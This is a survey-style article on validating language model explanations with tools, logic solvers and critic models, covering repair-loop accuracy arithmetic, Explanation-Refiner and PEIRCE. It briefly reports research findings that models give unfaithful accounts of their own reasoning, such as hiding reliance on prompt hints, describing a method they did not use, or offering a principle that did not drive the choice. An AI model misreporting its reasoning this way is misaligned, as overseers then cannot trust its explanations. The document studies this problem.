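# Checking Language Model Explanations: Validators with Domain Tools and Multi-Agent Critique

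## What it means to check a model's explanation

A language model usually gives reasons with its answer, such as a derivation, a list of steps or an account of causes. These reasons are its explanation, and they can be fluent but wrong. Researchers have built two kinds of system to address this. The first passes the explanation to a tool-augmented validator. A validator is a component that accepts a text, rejects it or reports faults, and a tool-augmented validator bases its judgement at least partly on running an outside program, such as a proof assistant, physics engine, code interpreter or search engine. The second uses model critics, which are language models that judge the text by reading it. Critics may comment on one another's answers and revise them, or argue about an answer before a judge.

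Suppose a model writes: "The coat's price went up by 20 per cent and then came down by 20 per cent. The two changes are the same size, so they cancel, and the coat costs what it did at the start." Current models rarely make mistakes on problems this easy, but the example is short enough to check in full.

A validator with a code interpreter would turn the claim into a calculation, run 100 × 1.2 × 0.8 and get 96. The explanation requires 100, so the validator would reject it, however well it reads. But the result doesn't show which sentence is wrong. The check also depends on whatever writes the calculation, usually another language model. If it wrote 100 + 20 − 20, the interpreter would return 100 and the validator would miss the error.

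A second model reading the same paragraph might point out that the reduction applies to the raised price, so 24 comes off, not 20. This is more useful than a bare number because it identifies the error. But the second model might also object to a correct sentence, or miss the error and agree with the paragraph. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language feedback, says the main limit of multi-agent critique is that models with shared biases reach a redundant consensus.

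### Three properties of an explanation

A model's explanation can be correct in three senses: its conclusion follows from its premises, its premises are true, or it accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

The coat paragraph has the first property. If the two changes were the same size in money, they would cancel, so a logic solver that took the paragraph's premises as given would accept it. But the premise that they are the same size is false. The opposite fault is just as easy to produce. "20 per cent of 120 is 24, so the price falls from 120 to 100" has a true premise, but its conclusion does not follow.

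Some systems check separately whether a conclusion follows from its premises and whether those premises are grounded. In *LogicTrack* (2026), a model writes each reasoning step as a context, a set of background assumptions and a conclusion, then translates all of it into a formal language. A solver adds the negation of the conclusion to the premises and checks for a contradiction. If it finds one, the conclusion follows. A separate judge assesses whether the assumptions are grounded. *VeriCoT* (2025) describes a similar check, but when a step does not follow from what came before, the system looks for the missing premises in the surrounding text. An explanation that passes is therefore valid relative to that text, which may be mistaken.

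Researchers call the third property faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's underlying reasoning process, and contrasts it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example of an explanation that is not faithful. Researchers examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation as it added 36 and 59, and found two parallel processes, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. When they asked Claude how it had got 95, it described carrying the 1, which correctly explains why 36 + 59 is 95 but is not how the model computed it.

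Neither remedy can close this gap by itself, because both check only the text. An interpreter would confirm the 95, a proof assistant could certify the longhand method, and a critic would approve it. These verdicts would all be correct, but they would reveal nothing about the parallel paths. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a program that computes a number sequence one term at a time, writing down 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 on its way to 42. The program needs those numbers, but they do not show how it computed any of them. A variant could add 10 to every number it writes, subtract 10 when it reads them back, and still reach 42. The paper argues that a model's written reasoning likewise stores state for the next stretch of computation, whatever it seems to mean as English.

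A model's explanation may be useful evidence even though it is sometimes unfaithful. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models often took an answer from a hint in the prompt without mentioning the hint in their stated reasoning, but it also cites work finding that the reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations from 18 models helped observers predict each model's answer to a slightly altered question. The observers were five other language models, and seeing the explanations removed between 11 and 37 per cent of their errors. Still, between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course and killing four men, or swerving and killing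 four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were swapped.

A critic reading only the first of those answers would have found little wrong with it. Running the model again on a changed input exposed the problem, and in the addition case, inspecting the network's internals did. Both methods test the model rather than its explanation. Whether such tests matter depends on how the explanation will be used. An engineer who wants a sound derivation can ignore how the model produced it, but an auditor who wants to know why a model refused someone a loan needs to know how the model reached that decision.

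### Draft, check, repair, recheck

Most tool-based and model-based checking follows the same loop. A model drafts an answer with its explanation, and a validator checks the draft. If the validator finds a fault, a model, often the original one, revises the draft, and the validator checks it again. The loop ends when the draft passes or the system runs out of attempts. In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues divide this process into initial response, feedback and refinement, and identify feedback as the bottleneck. Their survey found that correction worked well where reliable outside feedback was available, but it found no convincing case of a prompted model correcting itself on general tasks using only its own criticism.

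A check can produce a verdict, which is accept or reject, and feedback, which is whatever the check reports about the fault. For the coat, the verdict is "reject". "Expected 100, got 96" is thin feedback, and "the second percentage applies to a larger base" is rich feedback. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the difference in terms of control, with an outside signal determining when correction is needed and, in some cases, where. A system can act on a verdict alone by discarding the draft and sampling another, or by sampling several and keeping one that passes. To repair a particular sentence, the model needs feedback, which it still has to interpret. Tayal and colleagues note that a model may receive accurate tool output and attribute it to the wrong cause.

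A validator can miss an error by accepting a wrong explanation, or raise a false alarm by flagging a right one. A sound checker, such as a proof assistant, never accepts an output that breaks the formal rules it tests, but it can still miss errors that those rules don't cover. The interpreter that evaluated 100 + 20 − 20 followed the rules of arithmetic but missed the error, because the formula did not express the problem. Soundness doesn't limit false alarms either, since a strict checker may reject a good argument because it skips a step.

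### The arithmetic of a repair loop

Whether the loop is worth running depends on five rates. Let *p* be the share of first drafts that are right. The catch rate *c* is the share of wrong drafts that the validator flags, and the fix rate *r* is the share of those that the repair puts right. The false-alarm rate *f* is the share of right drafts that the validator flags, and the breakage rate *b* is the share of those that the needless repair then spoils. A right draft survives unless the system both flags and spoils it, which has probability *fb*. A wrong draft becomes right only if the system both catches and fixes it, which has probability *cr*. So after one pass

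accuracy = *p*(1 − *fb*) + (1 − *p*)*cr*,

and the loop helps only if (1 − *p*)*cr* exceeds *pfb*.

This form of the formula comes from *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026), a study by the company Leni of its own product, but the formula does not depend on the product. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) does the same accounting with two rates instead of four, one for wrong answers that become right (*cr*) and one for right answers that become wrong (*fb*). It also points out that the formula is an identity on any fixed set of before-and-after results, because it follows from counting them.

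This example compares a cautious validator and an eager one on 1,000 explanations, 800 of which are initially correct. The cautious validator has the rates that Dastidar measured for a spreadsheet checker, while the eager one is hypothetical.

| | Cautious checker | Eager critic |
|---|---|---|
| Rates | *c* = 0.2, *r* = 0.75, *f* = 0 | *c* = 0.6, *r* = 0.5, *f* = 0.2, *b* = 0.5 |
| Wrong drafts caught, of 200 | 40 | 120 |
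| Wrong drafts fixed | 30 | 60 |
| Right drafts flagged, of 800 | 0 | 160 |
| Right drafts spoiled | 0 | 80 |
| Right after one pass | 830 (0.83) | 780 (0.78) |

The eager critic catches three times as many errors and fixes twice as many, but it leaves the explanations worse overall than if they had not been checked. Correct drafts outnumber wrong ones four to one, so the critic introduces more errors than it removes, even though it damages only a modest share of the correct drafts and repairs a good share of the wrong ones.

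The loop helps when the ratio of the correction rate to the corruption rate, *cr*/*fb*, is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.8 the ratio must exceed 4, but the eager critic's is only 3. With a weaker author, at *p* = 0.6, the ratio need only exceed 1.5, and the same critic raises accuracy from 0.60 to 0.66. A critic that helps one model can therefore harm a more accurate successor. At *p* = 0.95 the ratio must exceed 19, and as Reitich observes, no correction rate can make up for a corruption rate above one in nineteen.

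Seeing a second opinion can make a model's answers less accurate. Reitich had Llama 3.2 solve 500 arithmetic problems, first alone and then with a worked solution from another model, Mistral. On the second attempt, Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 0.838 to 0.674. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 of 327 wrong answers and changed 10 of 173 right answers to wrong ones, raising its accuracy from 0.346 to 0.852. Neither model was told to criticise anything, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about critique. It does show that these rates depend on the particular pairing, prompt and set of problems, and are not fixed properties of a model.

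*Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng, 2026) derives the same threshold for self-critique, where a model reviews its own work, and tests it on several models. Whether a model gained or lost accuracy depended on how often it changed its own right answers to wrong ones, a rate that had to stay below about half a per cent. In these tests, o3-mini gained 3.4 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, o4-mini broke even, and GPT-5 was among those that lost accuracy. Prompting GPT-4o-mini to verify before changing anything cut its rate of new errors from 2 per cent to zero and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, and their figures will differ.

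Running a bad correction loop for more rounds does not fix it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, show that if the rates stay constant from round to round, accuracy converges on a level that does not depend on where it began. In the present notation that level is *cr*/(*fb* + *cr*). For the eager critic it is 0.75, so accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.78, then to 0.768, and keeps falling towards 0.75. For the cautious checker, which spoils no answers, the level is 100 per cent, but it would be unrealistic to expect a tool to reach that, even with many rounds.

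 A program that misses an error on the first pass will miss it again on the second if the draft has not changed.

The effects compound over a chain of steps. If an explanation has ten steps that must all be right, and each has an independent 0.95 probability of being right, the whole explanation is right about 60 per cent of the time. Running the cautious checker on every step raises that to about 65 per cent, while running the eager critic lowers it to 25 per cent.

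The same eager critic looks much better if the system withholds the explanations it flags instead of trying to repair them. The system then releases 720 explanations, of which 640, or 89 per cent, are right. With the cautious checker, it releases 960, of which 83 per cent are right. A validator can be a poor guide to repair and still a decent filter, provided that users can do without the explanations it withholds. Here the eager critic withholds 280, more than half of which are right.

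Most of the figures above score only the final answer. A model can reach a right answer through a wrong step, and these figures would still count it as correct.

### What a fair comparison needs

A loop uses extra computation, which helps even without any checking. The simplest way to use it is a majority vote, which samples several independent answers and takes the most common one. This is usually called self-consistency when one model supplies all the answers. If each of three answers is right with probability 0.8 and their errors are independent, the probability that at least two are right is 0.896, well above the cautious checker's 0.83. Samples from one model tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the true gain is smaller, but a validator should still do better than a majority vote.

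This is the reason for budget-matched comparisons, which give each method the same number of samples, tokens or model calls. Kamoi and colleagues found that studies of self-correction often left out strong enough baselines of this kind. Dastidar lists repeated sampling at a matched token budget among the comparisons still missing from the Leni study.

### The two positions

Advocates of tool-augmented validators argue that feedback worth acting on has to come from outside the models, because a critic model that shares the blind spots of the model that wrote the explanation will miss its errors. When a program can check a claim by computation, simulation or proof, the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the explanation is.

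Advocates of model critique hold that much of what an explanation asserts cannot be encoded in a program, while a model can read every sentence and point out what is wrong. Models that make different enough errors, or that have to argue against each other, can expose faults that a single model would miss.

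## How a validator built from separate tools works

A language model that judges an explanation by reading it can use only the text and what it learned in training, and sometimes these aren't enough. Checking a drug dosage may require current prescribing information, and the log of a program's run may not show what the program did to the files on a computer. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that in such cases the judge has to collect the missing evidence. A validator with tools can look up the dosage and open the files. Its advocates see this access to evidence from outside the model as its main advantage.

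Anyone who doubts such a check can also run it again. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a validator that saves every check with its inputs. It examined a fast routine for a matrix calculation that had a full score on a benchmark's own tests. After trying 4,083 matrices, the validator found and saved a two-by-two matrix for which the routine gave a wrong result. A sceptic can run the routine on that matrix and see the error. A model critic might have suspected the same flaw from reading the code, but rerunning the critic would not settle whether the flaw was real.

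The tools are separate from the model that uses them, so a developer can add or replace one without retraining anything. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) built a judge that works this way in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* To add a tool, a developer writes questions to determine whether the tool suits a text, a rule for acting on the answers, and the code that runs the tool. The alternative is to train a model to call tools. Findeis and colleagues tried one such model, Themis, and it did no better than guessing on their data. They say their set-up may be at fault, and Themis's code tool relies on ready-made tests that their data did not include.

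### From explanation to verdict

An explanation usually makes several claims, so the validator first splits the text into separate claims. The paragraph about the coat contains at least three: the price rose and then fell by 20 per cent, the two changes are the same size, and they therefore cancel. For factual prose, the judge by Findeis and colleagues asks a language model to list the separate facts and then rewrite each one so that it makes sense alone, because a search for "it was completed in 1372" doesn't specify what was completed. The system in *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) compares two answers to the same question and checks only the facts on which they differ. This needs fewer searches, but it doesn't check for errors that both answers share.

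Sun and colleagues also record which claims depend on which others, so that when one fails, every step that relies on it becomes unsupported. A separate model writes down what the task requires without seeing the answer. If it saw the answer, it could adopt a weaker standard from it, such as treating "the provided tests pass" as the whole goal.

The validator then needs a tool for each claim. The simplest systems follow a fixed rule that sends arithmetic to an interpreter and factual claims to a search engine. You et al. describe three more flexible designs. Some judges call a tool only when the existing evidence seems insufficient, some use the result of one call to choose the next, and some run new experiments, such as operating an app to see how it behaves. *VerifiAgent* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2025) leaves the choice to GPT-4o. GPT-4o picked the Python interpreter for 98.6 per cent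 of its checks on a set of maths problems, and always chose the symbolic solver for logic puzzles and the search engine for common-sense questions. Each test set contains only one kind of problem, which makes the choice easy.

Next, a model has to turn the claim into something the tool can process, such as a search query, a script or a set of logical formulas. If a user has asked for an answer of under 200 words, for example, the model in the system by Peng and colleagues writes a short Python script that counts the words and returns 1 or 0. If the script crashes, the model receives the error message and rewrites the script. This repairs broken scripts but doesn't catch one that runs without errors and tests the wrong thing, as 100 + 20 − 20 did for the coat.

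Running the check is the most mechanical step, but it can also fail. Sun and colleagues distinguish four outcomes: the claim holds, the check refutes it, the check is unavailable in that environment, or the check does not finish. Only the first outcome counts in the claim's favour.

Someone or something must then interpret the tool's result. Numbers are easy to compare, but a search returns pages of prose, and a language model usually decides whether they support the claim. Findeis and colleagues say that their fact checker relies on the model's judgement here. VerifiAgent instead solves the problem again with the tool and compares its result with the original. This tests the conclusion more than the explanation, so an earlier stage, in which the model checks the steps for gaps and inconsistencies without a tool, has to catch any bad step that leads to a right answer.

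Systems differ most in how they combine the findings. Peng and colleagues add the scores from the checks to a score for how much people would like the answer, with equal weights, so a pleasing style can outweigh a factual error. Findeis and colleagues give all the tool outputs to a language model, which makes the final choice. Sun and colleagues use an ordinary program with fixed rules, so no language model can award a pass. The program rejects an answer if any requirement is refuted and passes it in full only if every required check succeeds. *VReAct* (2026), a design for language model agents, also makes binding verdicts part of its definition of verification. A component other than the author must give the verdict, and a controller must enforce it.

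Finally, the designer must decide what happens when no tool applies. The judge by Findeis and colleagues falls back on a plain language model judge, so it always returns a verdict, but the verdict alone does not show whether a tool contributed. The system by Sun and colleagues reports that it could not verify the answer. VerifiAgent requests another answer each time it rejects one, and if no answer passes within the allowed attempts, it takes a majority vote.

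When Han and colleagues removed VerifiAgent's tools, its accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.75 in judging maths solutions and from 0.84 to 0.78 on common-sense questions. GPT-4o had solved 69.4 per cent of the maths problems correctly. Together with the published precision and recall, this implies that the validator caught about a quarter of the wrong solutions without tools and about two thirds with them. The estimated share of correct solutions it wrongly rejected also rose with tools, from about 2 per cent to about 8 per cent, but most of the additional solutions it rejected were wrong.

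You et al. found less consistent results when they compared judges on shared benchmarks. On one, a judge that runs code scored 83.7 per cent, against 73.9 for the best ordinary reasoning judge. However, the other four judges that make explicit checks, most of them with tools, scored below all three ordinary ones. On another benchmark, the best ordinary judge was ahead by a point. These benchmarks present fixed pairs of answers and only partly test whether a judge can find outside evidence. The judges also run on different small models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the tools.

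### A judge with search, code and maths tools

The judge by Findeis and colleagues reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. First, a language model answers a fixed set of questions about each response, such as whether it might benefit from running code. The system then runs every tool that the model's answers identify as suitable. The fact checker searches the web, and the code checker uses OpenAI's code interpreter to write and run tests. The maths checker uses the same interpreter with different instructions, because the code checker had not worked well on maths in early trials. A language model then uses the tool results to choose between the two responses. If no tool suits either response, the system returns the verdict of a plain judge. If a tool suits only one of them, the system returns the plain judge's verdict half the time.

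Findeis and colleagues wanted pairs of answers on which plain judges still made mistakes, so they built three new datasets. For long factual answers, they had GPT-4o mini write two answers to each of 100 prompts, then planted one to three errors in one of them. In one pair, the Leaning Tower of Pisa has nine storeys in one answer and eight in the other. The fact checker would extract each storey count, add the tower's name, search for the resulting claim and mark it as supported or not. For code, they paired correct solutions to 310 competition problems with failed attempts by GPT-4. For maths, they took 116 school problems that GPT-4o had got wrong and paired its answers with the correct ones. They also used RewardMATH, an existing set of maths problems.

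The scores below are the percentage of pairs on which the judge picked the answer labelled as better. Guessing would score 50. The simple prompt asks which text is better, while the longer ArenaHard prompt has the judge write its own answer first.

| Test | Plain judge | Agreement without tools | Agreement with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63 | 81 |
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, ArenaHard | 78 | 80 |
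| Competition code | GPT-3.5 Turbo, simple prompt | 31 | 71 |
| Competition code | GPT-4o, ArenaHard | 38 | 72 |
| RewardMATH | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 75 | 93 |
| RewardMATH | GPT-4o, ArenaHard | 88 | 93 |

On factual answers, adding tools raised the simple judge's score by 18 points, but a better prompt alone raised it by 15. The two scores with tools are close because they come from nearly the same system, which fell back on the plain judge for only 2.2 per cent of these pairs. The 2-point gain over the well-prompted judge is therefore probably the fairest measure of what the search added. Three human annotators without special expertise agreed with the labels 77 per cent of the time, excluding the 18 per cent of cases they called a tie.

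The large gain on code is measured against plain judges that scored below chance. All the wrong solutions came from GPT-4, and Findeis and colleagues suspect that the judges favoured code written in a style like their own. If GPT-3.5 Turbo made a clear choice every time, always picking the answer it rejected would have scored 69 per cent, almost as much as running the code. The tools did remove a serious bias, since the system with code execution no longer preferred GPT-4's wrong solutions. But a test set in which the right and wrong solutions came from the same mix of authors would give a better measure of how many bugs code execution found.

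On the hard school problems, the judge with tools reached only about 56 per cent, and the plain ArenaHard judge beat every version of it. One pair of answers may show why. A lemon tree costs $90 to plant and earns $7.50 a year after expenses, and the problem is to find how many years pass before its owner starts earning money on it. Both answers divide 90 by 7.5 and get 12, but the one labelled correct adds a year to get 13, because the owner only breaks even in year 12. A code interpreter would confirm the arithmetic in both answers, but it wouldn't settle what "starts earning money" means.

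On easy code, adding the tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 percentage points, possibly because running the code added noise. Plain judges based on GPT-4 models were already right on more than 97 per cent of those pairs. With so few errors left to find, even occasional false alarms outweigh the gains, as they do in a repair loop.

Findeis and colleagues also tested the judge on general chat and safety questions, for which they had built no tool. It fell back to the plain judge on 73.9 per cent of them and lost at most about 2 points. They inspected 30 response pairs on which the judge had used tools and chosen wrongly. In 9, it had used the wrong tool. Some of these involved harmful requests, where the better response was a refusal, but the judge ran the fact checker and picked the more accurate response. In 18, the judge was wrong both with and without tools, and 6 of those also involved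 an unsuitable tool. They recommend keeping each tool's domain narrow, because running a tool where it isn't needed can make the judge worse.

Tools alone did not produce the gains. When Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-4o a search tool and a code interpreter but left out the prescribed steps, it did not do noticeably better on any of four datasets than it did without the tools. With the longer prompt, it often failed to return its verdict in the required format.

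### PEIRCE: critics that pass or fail and critics that score

*PEIRCE* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework specifically for explanations. It retrieves relevant facts from a knowledge base, has a language model draft an explanation, sends the draft to critics, and returns their feedback to the model for another draft. A critic is any component that evaluates the draft, including a theorem prover. The critics share an interface, so a developer can swap one for another.

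Hard critics test whether the conclusion follows, and return 1 or 0. PEIRCE supplies two, based on the proof assistant Isabelle and the logic programming language Prolog. In each, a language model first translates the problem and the explanation into formal statements. If the prover finds a proof, the critic returns it. Otherwise, the critic reports where the attempt failed. For example, one explanation had to show that a baby is unhappy, given that an infant is crying in a crib. The first draft linked crying to unhappiness but failed, and the explanation passed once the second draft added that an infant is a type of baby.

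Soft critics score the English text directly. Parsimony counts the concepts in the explanation that are not in the original problem, so lower is better. Coherence uses a model trained to estimate how strongly one sentence supports another, and averages its scores over the explanation's if–then steps, so higher is better. Uncertainty uses a model trained on hedging language to measure the effect of words such as "probably" and "might be", and lower is better.

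In one example, a cat has chased a bird, and the task is to decide whether the bird flew away or caught a worm. The language model has to write an explanation for each outcome. GPT-4o's first explanation is that the bird perceived a threat, took evasive action and flew off. Its second is that the bird was too startled to go on foraging, came across a worm by accident and caught it. Quan and colleagues published these scores for GPT-4o's explanations and for a similar pair by GPT-3.5:

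| Author and outcome | Coherence (higher is better) | Parsimony (lower is better) | Uncertainty (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, flew away | 0.25 | 6 | 1.03 |
| GPT-4o, caught a worm | 0.09 | 9 | 2.33 |
| GPT-3.5, flew away | 0.06 | 1 | 1.39 |
| GPT-3.5, caught a worm | −0.05 | 2 | 1.65 |

PEIRCE takes a majority vote of the three critics. For GPT-4o, the first explanation has higher coherence, introduces three fewer concepts and hedges less, so it wins all three votes. It also wins all three for GPT-3.5, though by smaller margins.

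The scores are meaningful only for comparing rival explanations from the same model. GPT-4o's story about the worm has a higher coherence score than GPT-3.5's sensible account of the bird flying away, and GPT-3.5's worm story introduces fewer concepts than GPT-4o's sensible account. In each of these cross-model comparisons, one critic would vote for the worm story, though the sensible account would still win two to one.

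None of the three critics checks facts about cats or birds. They pick the right answer here because a far-fetched story tends to need extra steps and more hedging. They would be more likely to miss a short, confident falsehood. The coat paragraph introduces almost nothing that isn't in the problem and contains no hedges, so it would probably score well on parsimony and uncertainty. A hard critic such as a prover, by contrast, might accept both stories about the bird, because each is a chain of if–then statements that leads to its conclusion, and a prover doesn't test which chain is more plausible. This is a good reason to use both kinds of critic, but Quan and colleagues tested the soft critics on only 20 questions, too few to show how often the vote would fail.

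### Where a language model still decides

In most of these systems, a language model splits the text, chooses the tool, writes the tool's input and reads its output. These steps may be unreliable even when the tool itself is reliable. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the reliability of fixed rules and a language model in a validator that checks the requests models send to software tools. The rules test the form of a request, and the language model tests its meaning. For example, a request for the share price of "Apple Inc." has the right form, since the name is a piece of text, but the tool needs the ticker symbol AAPL. The rules caught every error of form, while the language model caught between 63 and 71 per cent of the errors of meaning, depending on which of three models was used. The validator rejected no correct requests in this test.

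The model first splits the explanation into claims, so errors in this step affect everything after it. If the model leaves out a claim, no tool will examine it, and if it garbles one, the tool will check the garbled version. You et al. call this upstream lock-in.

Routing errors are easier to measure, because researchers can replace the model's choice with the correct one. Peng and colleagues did this for their system, which has one checker for facts and another for instructions such as word limits. When GPT-4o mini chose the checker, the system picked the better answer on 73.1, 68.2 and 75.5 per cent of pairs in three benchmarks. With the right checker chosen in advance, it scored 76.7, 70.1 and 77.5. Correct routing helped a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, much more on the two factual benchmarks, raising its scores from 66.4 to 79.5 and from 52.9 to 73.1. Both were higher than GPT-4o mini's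 scores with or without correct routing. A weak model may therefore make a good validator if it does not have to choose the tool itself.

Outside evidence can also make a judgement worse. Peng and colleagues' fact checker can use either the model's own memory or a Google search. Switching from memory to search lowered GPT-4o mini's score on the second of these benchmarks from 68.2 to 60.7, perhaps because the results contained irrelevant material. The same switch raised Llama's score on that benchmark from 52.9 to 55.2. Whether search helps depends on what the model already knows and how well it can pick out the relevant passage.

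Sun and colleagues tried to limit such errors by dividing the work among six model roles, including one that proposes a check, one that runs it and one that reviews the result. They tested the system on command-line tasks, asking it to pick a successful attempt from five recorded ones. On the 36 tasks where some attempts had succeeded and others had failed, the system chose correctly on 30, while a judge that used the same model to score the written record chose correctly on 24. The comparison did not give both methods equal time, since the system took tens of minutes to check each attempt and the judge took only seconds for each comparison.

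In two of the validator's six failures, the decisive check could not run. In two others, the validator read the instructions too literally and rejected the only successful attempt, in one case because the program imported a standard Python module that the task had not listed. In the remaining two, the evidence was circular because the validator tested a failed attempt against the state that attempt had left the computer in. On a database recovery task, for example, it relied on the database that the agent under examination had repaired.

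Sun and colleagues reran selected cases with a stronger model in every role, which corrected some errors in finding and reading evidence. On one task, the weaker model had rejected a correct answer because no output displayed a software version number. The stronger model treated the record of the software's use as sufficient evidence. But it still accepted the repaired database and rejected the program with the extra module.

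## Checking explanations with logic solvers and proof assistants

A set of statements entails a conclusion if the conclusion must be true whenever all the statements are true. "The cat is on the mat" entails "something is on the mat" but not "the cat is asleep", even if the cat is asleep. An explanation is logically valid if it and the facts of the problem together entail the answer. Validity is hard to judge by reading, because people and language models automatically fill in missing steps from general knowledge.

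A proof assistant is a program that checks a proof line by line. The user writes axioms, which the program accepts without proof, and a theorem to prove from them, all in a formal language. The user then writes the proof, and the program accepts a line only if it follows from the axioms and earlier lines by fixed rules of logic. Two widely used proof assistants, Isabelle and Lean, can also search for short stretches of proof, so the user doesn't have to write out every trivial step.

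A logic solver searches for a way to make a set of formulas all true, without needing a proof from its user. If the premises and the negation of the conclusion cannot all be true together, the conclusion follows from the premises. Many of the systems below use Z3, an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which handles arithmetic as well as pure logic.

Logic solvers and proof assistants cannot process English, so a language model first has to translate the explanation into formulas. Most of the difficulties in this section come from this step, which researchers call autoformalisation.

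### Explanation-Refiner

*Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) introduces Explanation-Refiner, a repair loop built around Isabelle. Each problem has a premise, a hypothesis, and an explanation made up of one or more facts. The system tries to show that the premise and the facts together entail the hypothesis. Quan and colleagues later reused the loop as the Isabelle critic in PEIRCE.

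A language model first translates each fact into an axiom, and the premise and hypothesis into a theorem with the premise as its assumption and the hypothesis as its conclusion. The translation represents each action as a separate event, with an agent that performs it and a patient that undergoes it, to preserve who did what to whom. "A woman is playing the violin" becomes a woman *x*, a violin *y* and a playing event *e*, where *x* is the agent of *e* and *y* is its patient.

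Isabelle then checks the formulas and reports errors such as missing brackets, undefined names and type mismatches. A type mismatch occurs, for example, when the code declares "At" as a relation between an event and a thing but then uses it between two things. The language model uses the error message to correct the code, with up to three attempts.

Next, the model drafts a proof, first in English and then in Isabelle's language. The English draft identifies which facts the argument needs and which are redundant. Each line of the formal version gives a claim, the facts that support it, and a tactic, a built-in procedure for finding the intermediate steps.

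If Isabelle accepts every line, the system accepts the explanation. If a line fails, or Isabelle is still working on it after 65 seconds, the system finds the line and axioms involved in the first error. It removes any facts that the proof did not use and asks the model to rewrite the others based on the error. The system then translates the new explanation and checks it again.

A pass is more informative than a failure because it shows that a proof exists, at least for the formulas. A failure may mean only that the model wrote a bad proof of a valid argument, in which case the loop rewrites an explanation that had nothing wrong with it.

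### The infant in the crib

The previous section mentioned an explanation that failed until it stated that an infant is a type of baby. The premise is "An infant is in a crib and crying", and the hypothesis is "A baby is unhappy". The first explanation states only that if the infant is crying, it can be assumed that they are unhappy.

In the formulas below, ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then". The first axiom comes from Quan and colleagues' prompts for Explanation-Refiner, and the other formulas follow the same conventions.

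- **Axiom 1:** ∀*x e*. Infant(*x*) ∧ Crying(*e*) ∧ Agent(*e*, *x*) → Unhappy(*x*)
- **Assume:** Infant(*a*) ∧ Crib(*c*) ∧ In(*a*, *c*) ∧ Crying(*k*) ∧ Agent(*k*, *a*)
- **Show:** ∃*x*. Baby(*x*) ∧ Unhappy(*x*)

Axiom 1 applies to every *x* and *e*, so it applies to the infant *a* and the crying event *k*. The premise meets all three of the axiom's conditions, so Unhappy(*a*) follows. The theorem also requires Baby(*a*), but neither the axiom nor the premise contains the word "Baby", so the proof stops there.

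In Isabelle, "Infant" and "Baby" are unrelated labels, and replacing them with P and Q would change nothing. The formulas allow a situation in which *a* is an unhappy infant and nothing is a baby. The axiom and the premise are then true but the hypothesis is false, so the entailment fails.

In the second round, GPT-4o added "An infant is a type of baby":

- **Axiom 2:** ∀*x*. Infant(*x*) → Baby(*x*)

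Now Baby(*a*) follows from Infant(*a*). Together with Unhappy(*a*), it gives an unhappy baby, which proves the theorem.

Few readers would have called the first explanation wrong, but the check exposed an unstated assumption in it. This is useful if the assumption is doubtful, but pedantic otherwise.

In another published example, the loop rejects an explanation for poor reasons. The premise describes a bartender "dressed in all black", and the hypothesis is "A person in black". The first explanation was that a bartender, who is a person, is wearing black. The model translated this as "there is a bartender who is a person and is in black", which entails the hypothesis by itself. But in its proof, the model tried to show that the particular bartender in the premise was a person. That line failed, so the system rejected an explanation that was valid as translated.

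The second version said that a bartender is a person and a person who is wearing black is in black. It failed because the premise's formula used "dress" and the explanation's formula used "wearing". The third version replaced "wearing" with "dressed in" and passed. Both rejections were false alarms, as defined in the first section.

### Results from 2024

Quan and colleagues tested Explanation-Refiner on 300 problems from three datasets, with five language models and at most ten rounds of repair. People wrote the original explanations, and the models had to translate, prove and repair them. The table gives the percentage of explanations that passed with GPT-4, the strongest of the five.

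| Dataset | Facts per explanation | Passed at first | Passed after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (everyday scenes) | 1 | 36 | 84 |
| QASC (science questions) | usually 2 | 12 | 55 |
| WorldTree (school science) | 1 to 16 | 2 | 37 |

Quan and colleagues found that low initial pass rates, such as the 2 per cent on WorldTree, often came from syntax errors in the translation, which left Isabelle with nothing it could try to prove. A failure therefore did not necessarily mean that the explanation was bad. When GPT-4 replaced Llama 2 70B as the translator, with Llama still in every other role, the pass rate on e-SNLI rose from 7 to 65 per cent. GPT-3.5 gained much less from the same change, rising from 44 to 48 per cent on QASC and from 29 to 34 per cent on WorldTree.

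Longer explanations did worse partly because they give the translator more chances to fail. Even after the most effective syntax repairs, an average of 10.27 sets of formulas still contained errors on WorldTree, compared with 2.45 on e-SNLI. The translations also have to use consistent wording. If one fact uses "wearing" and another "dressed", the proof cannot connect them, and each extra fact creates more chances for a mismatch. The proof is also harder because it has to establish several intermediate results and then combine them. Repair can make explanations even longer, because the usual way to close a gap is to add another sentence.

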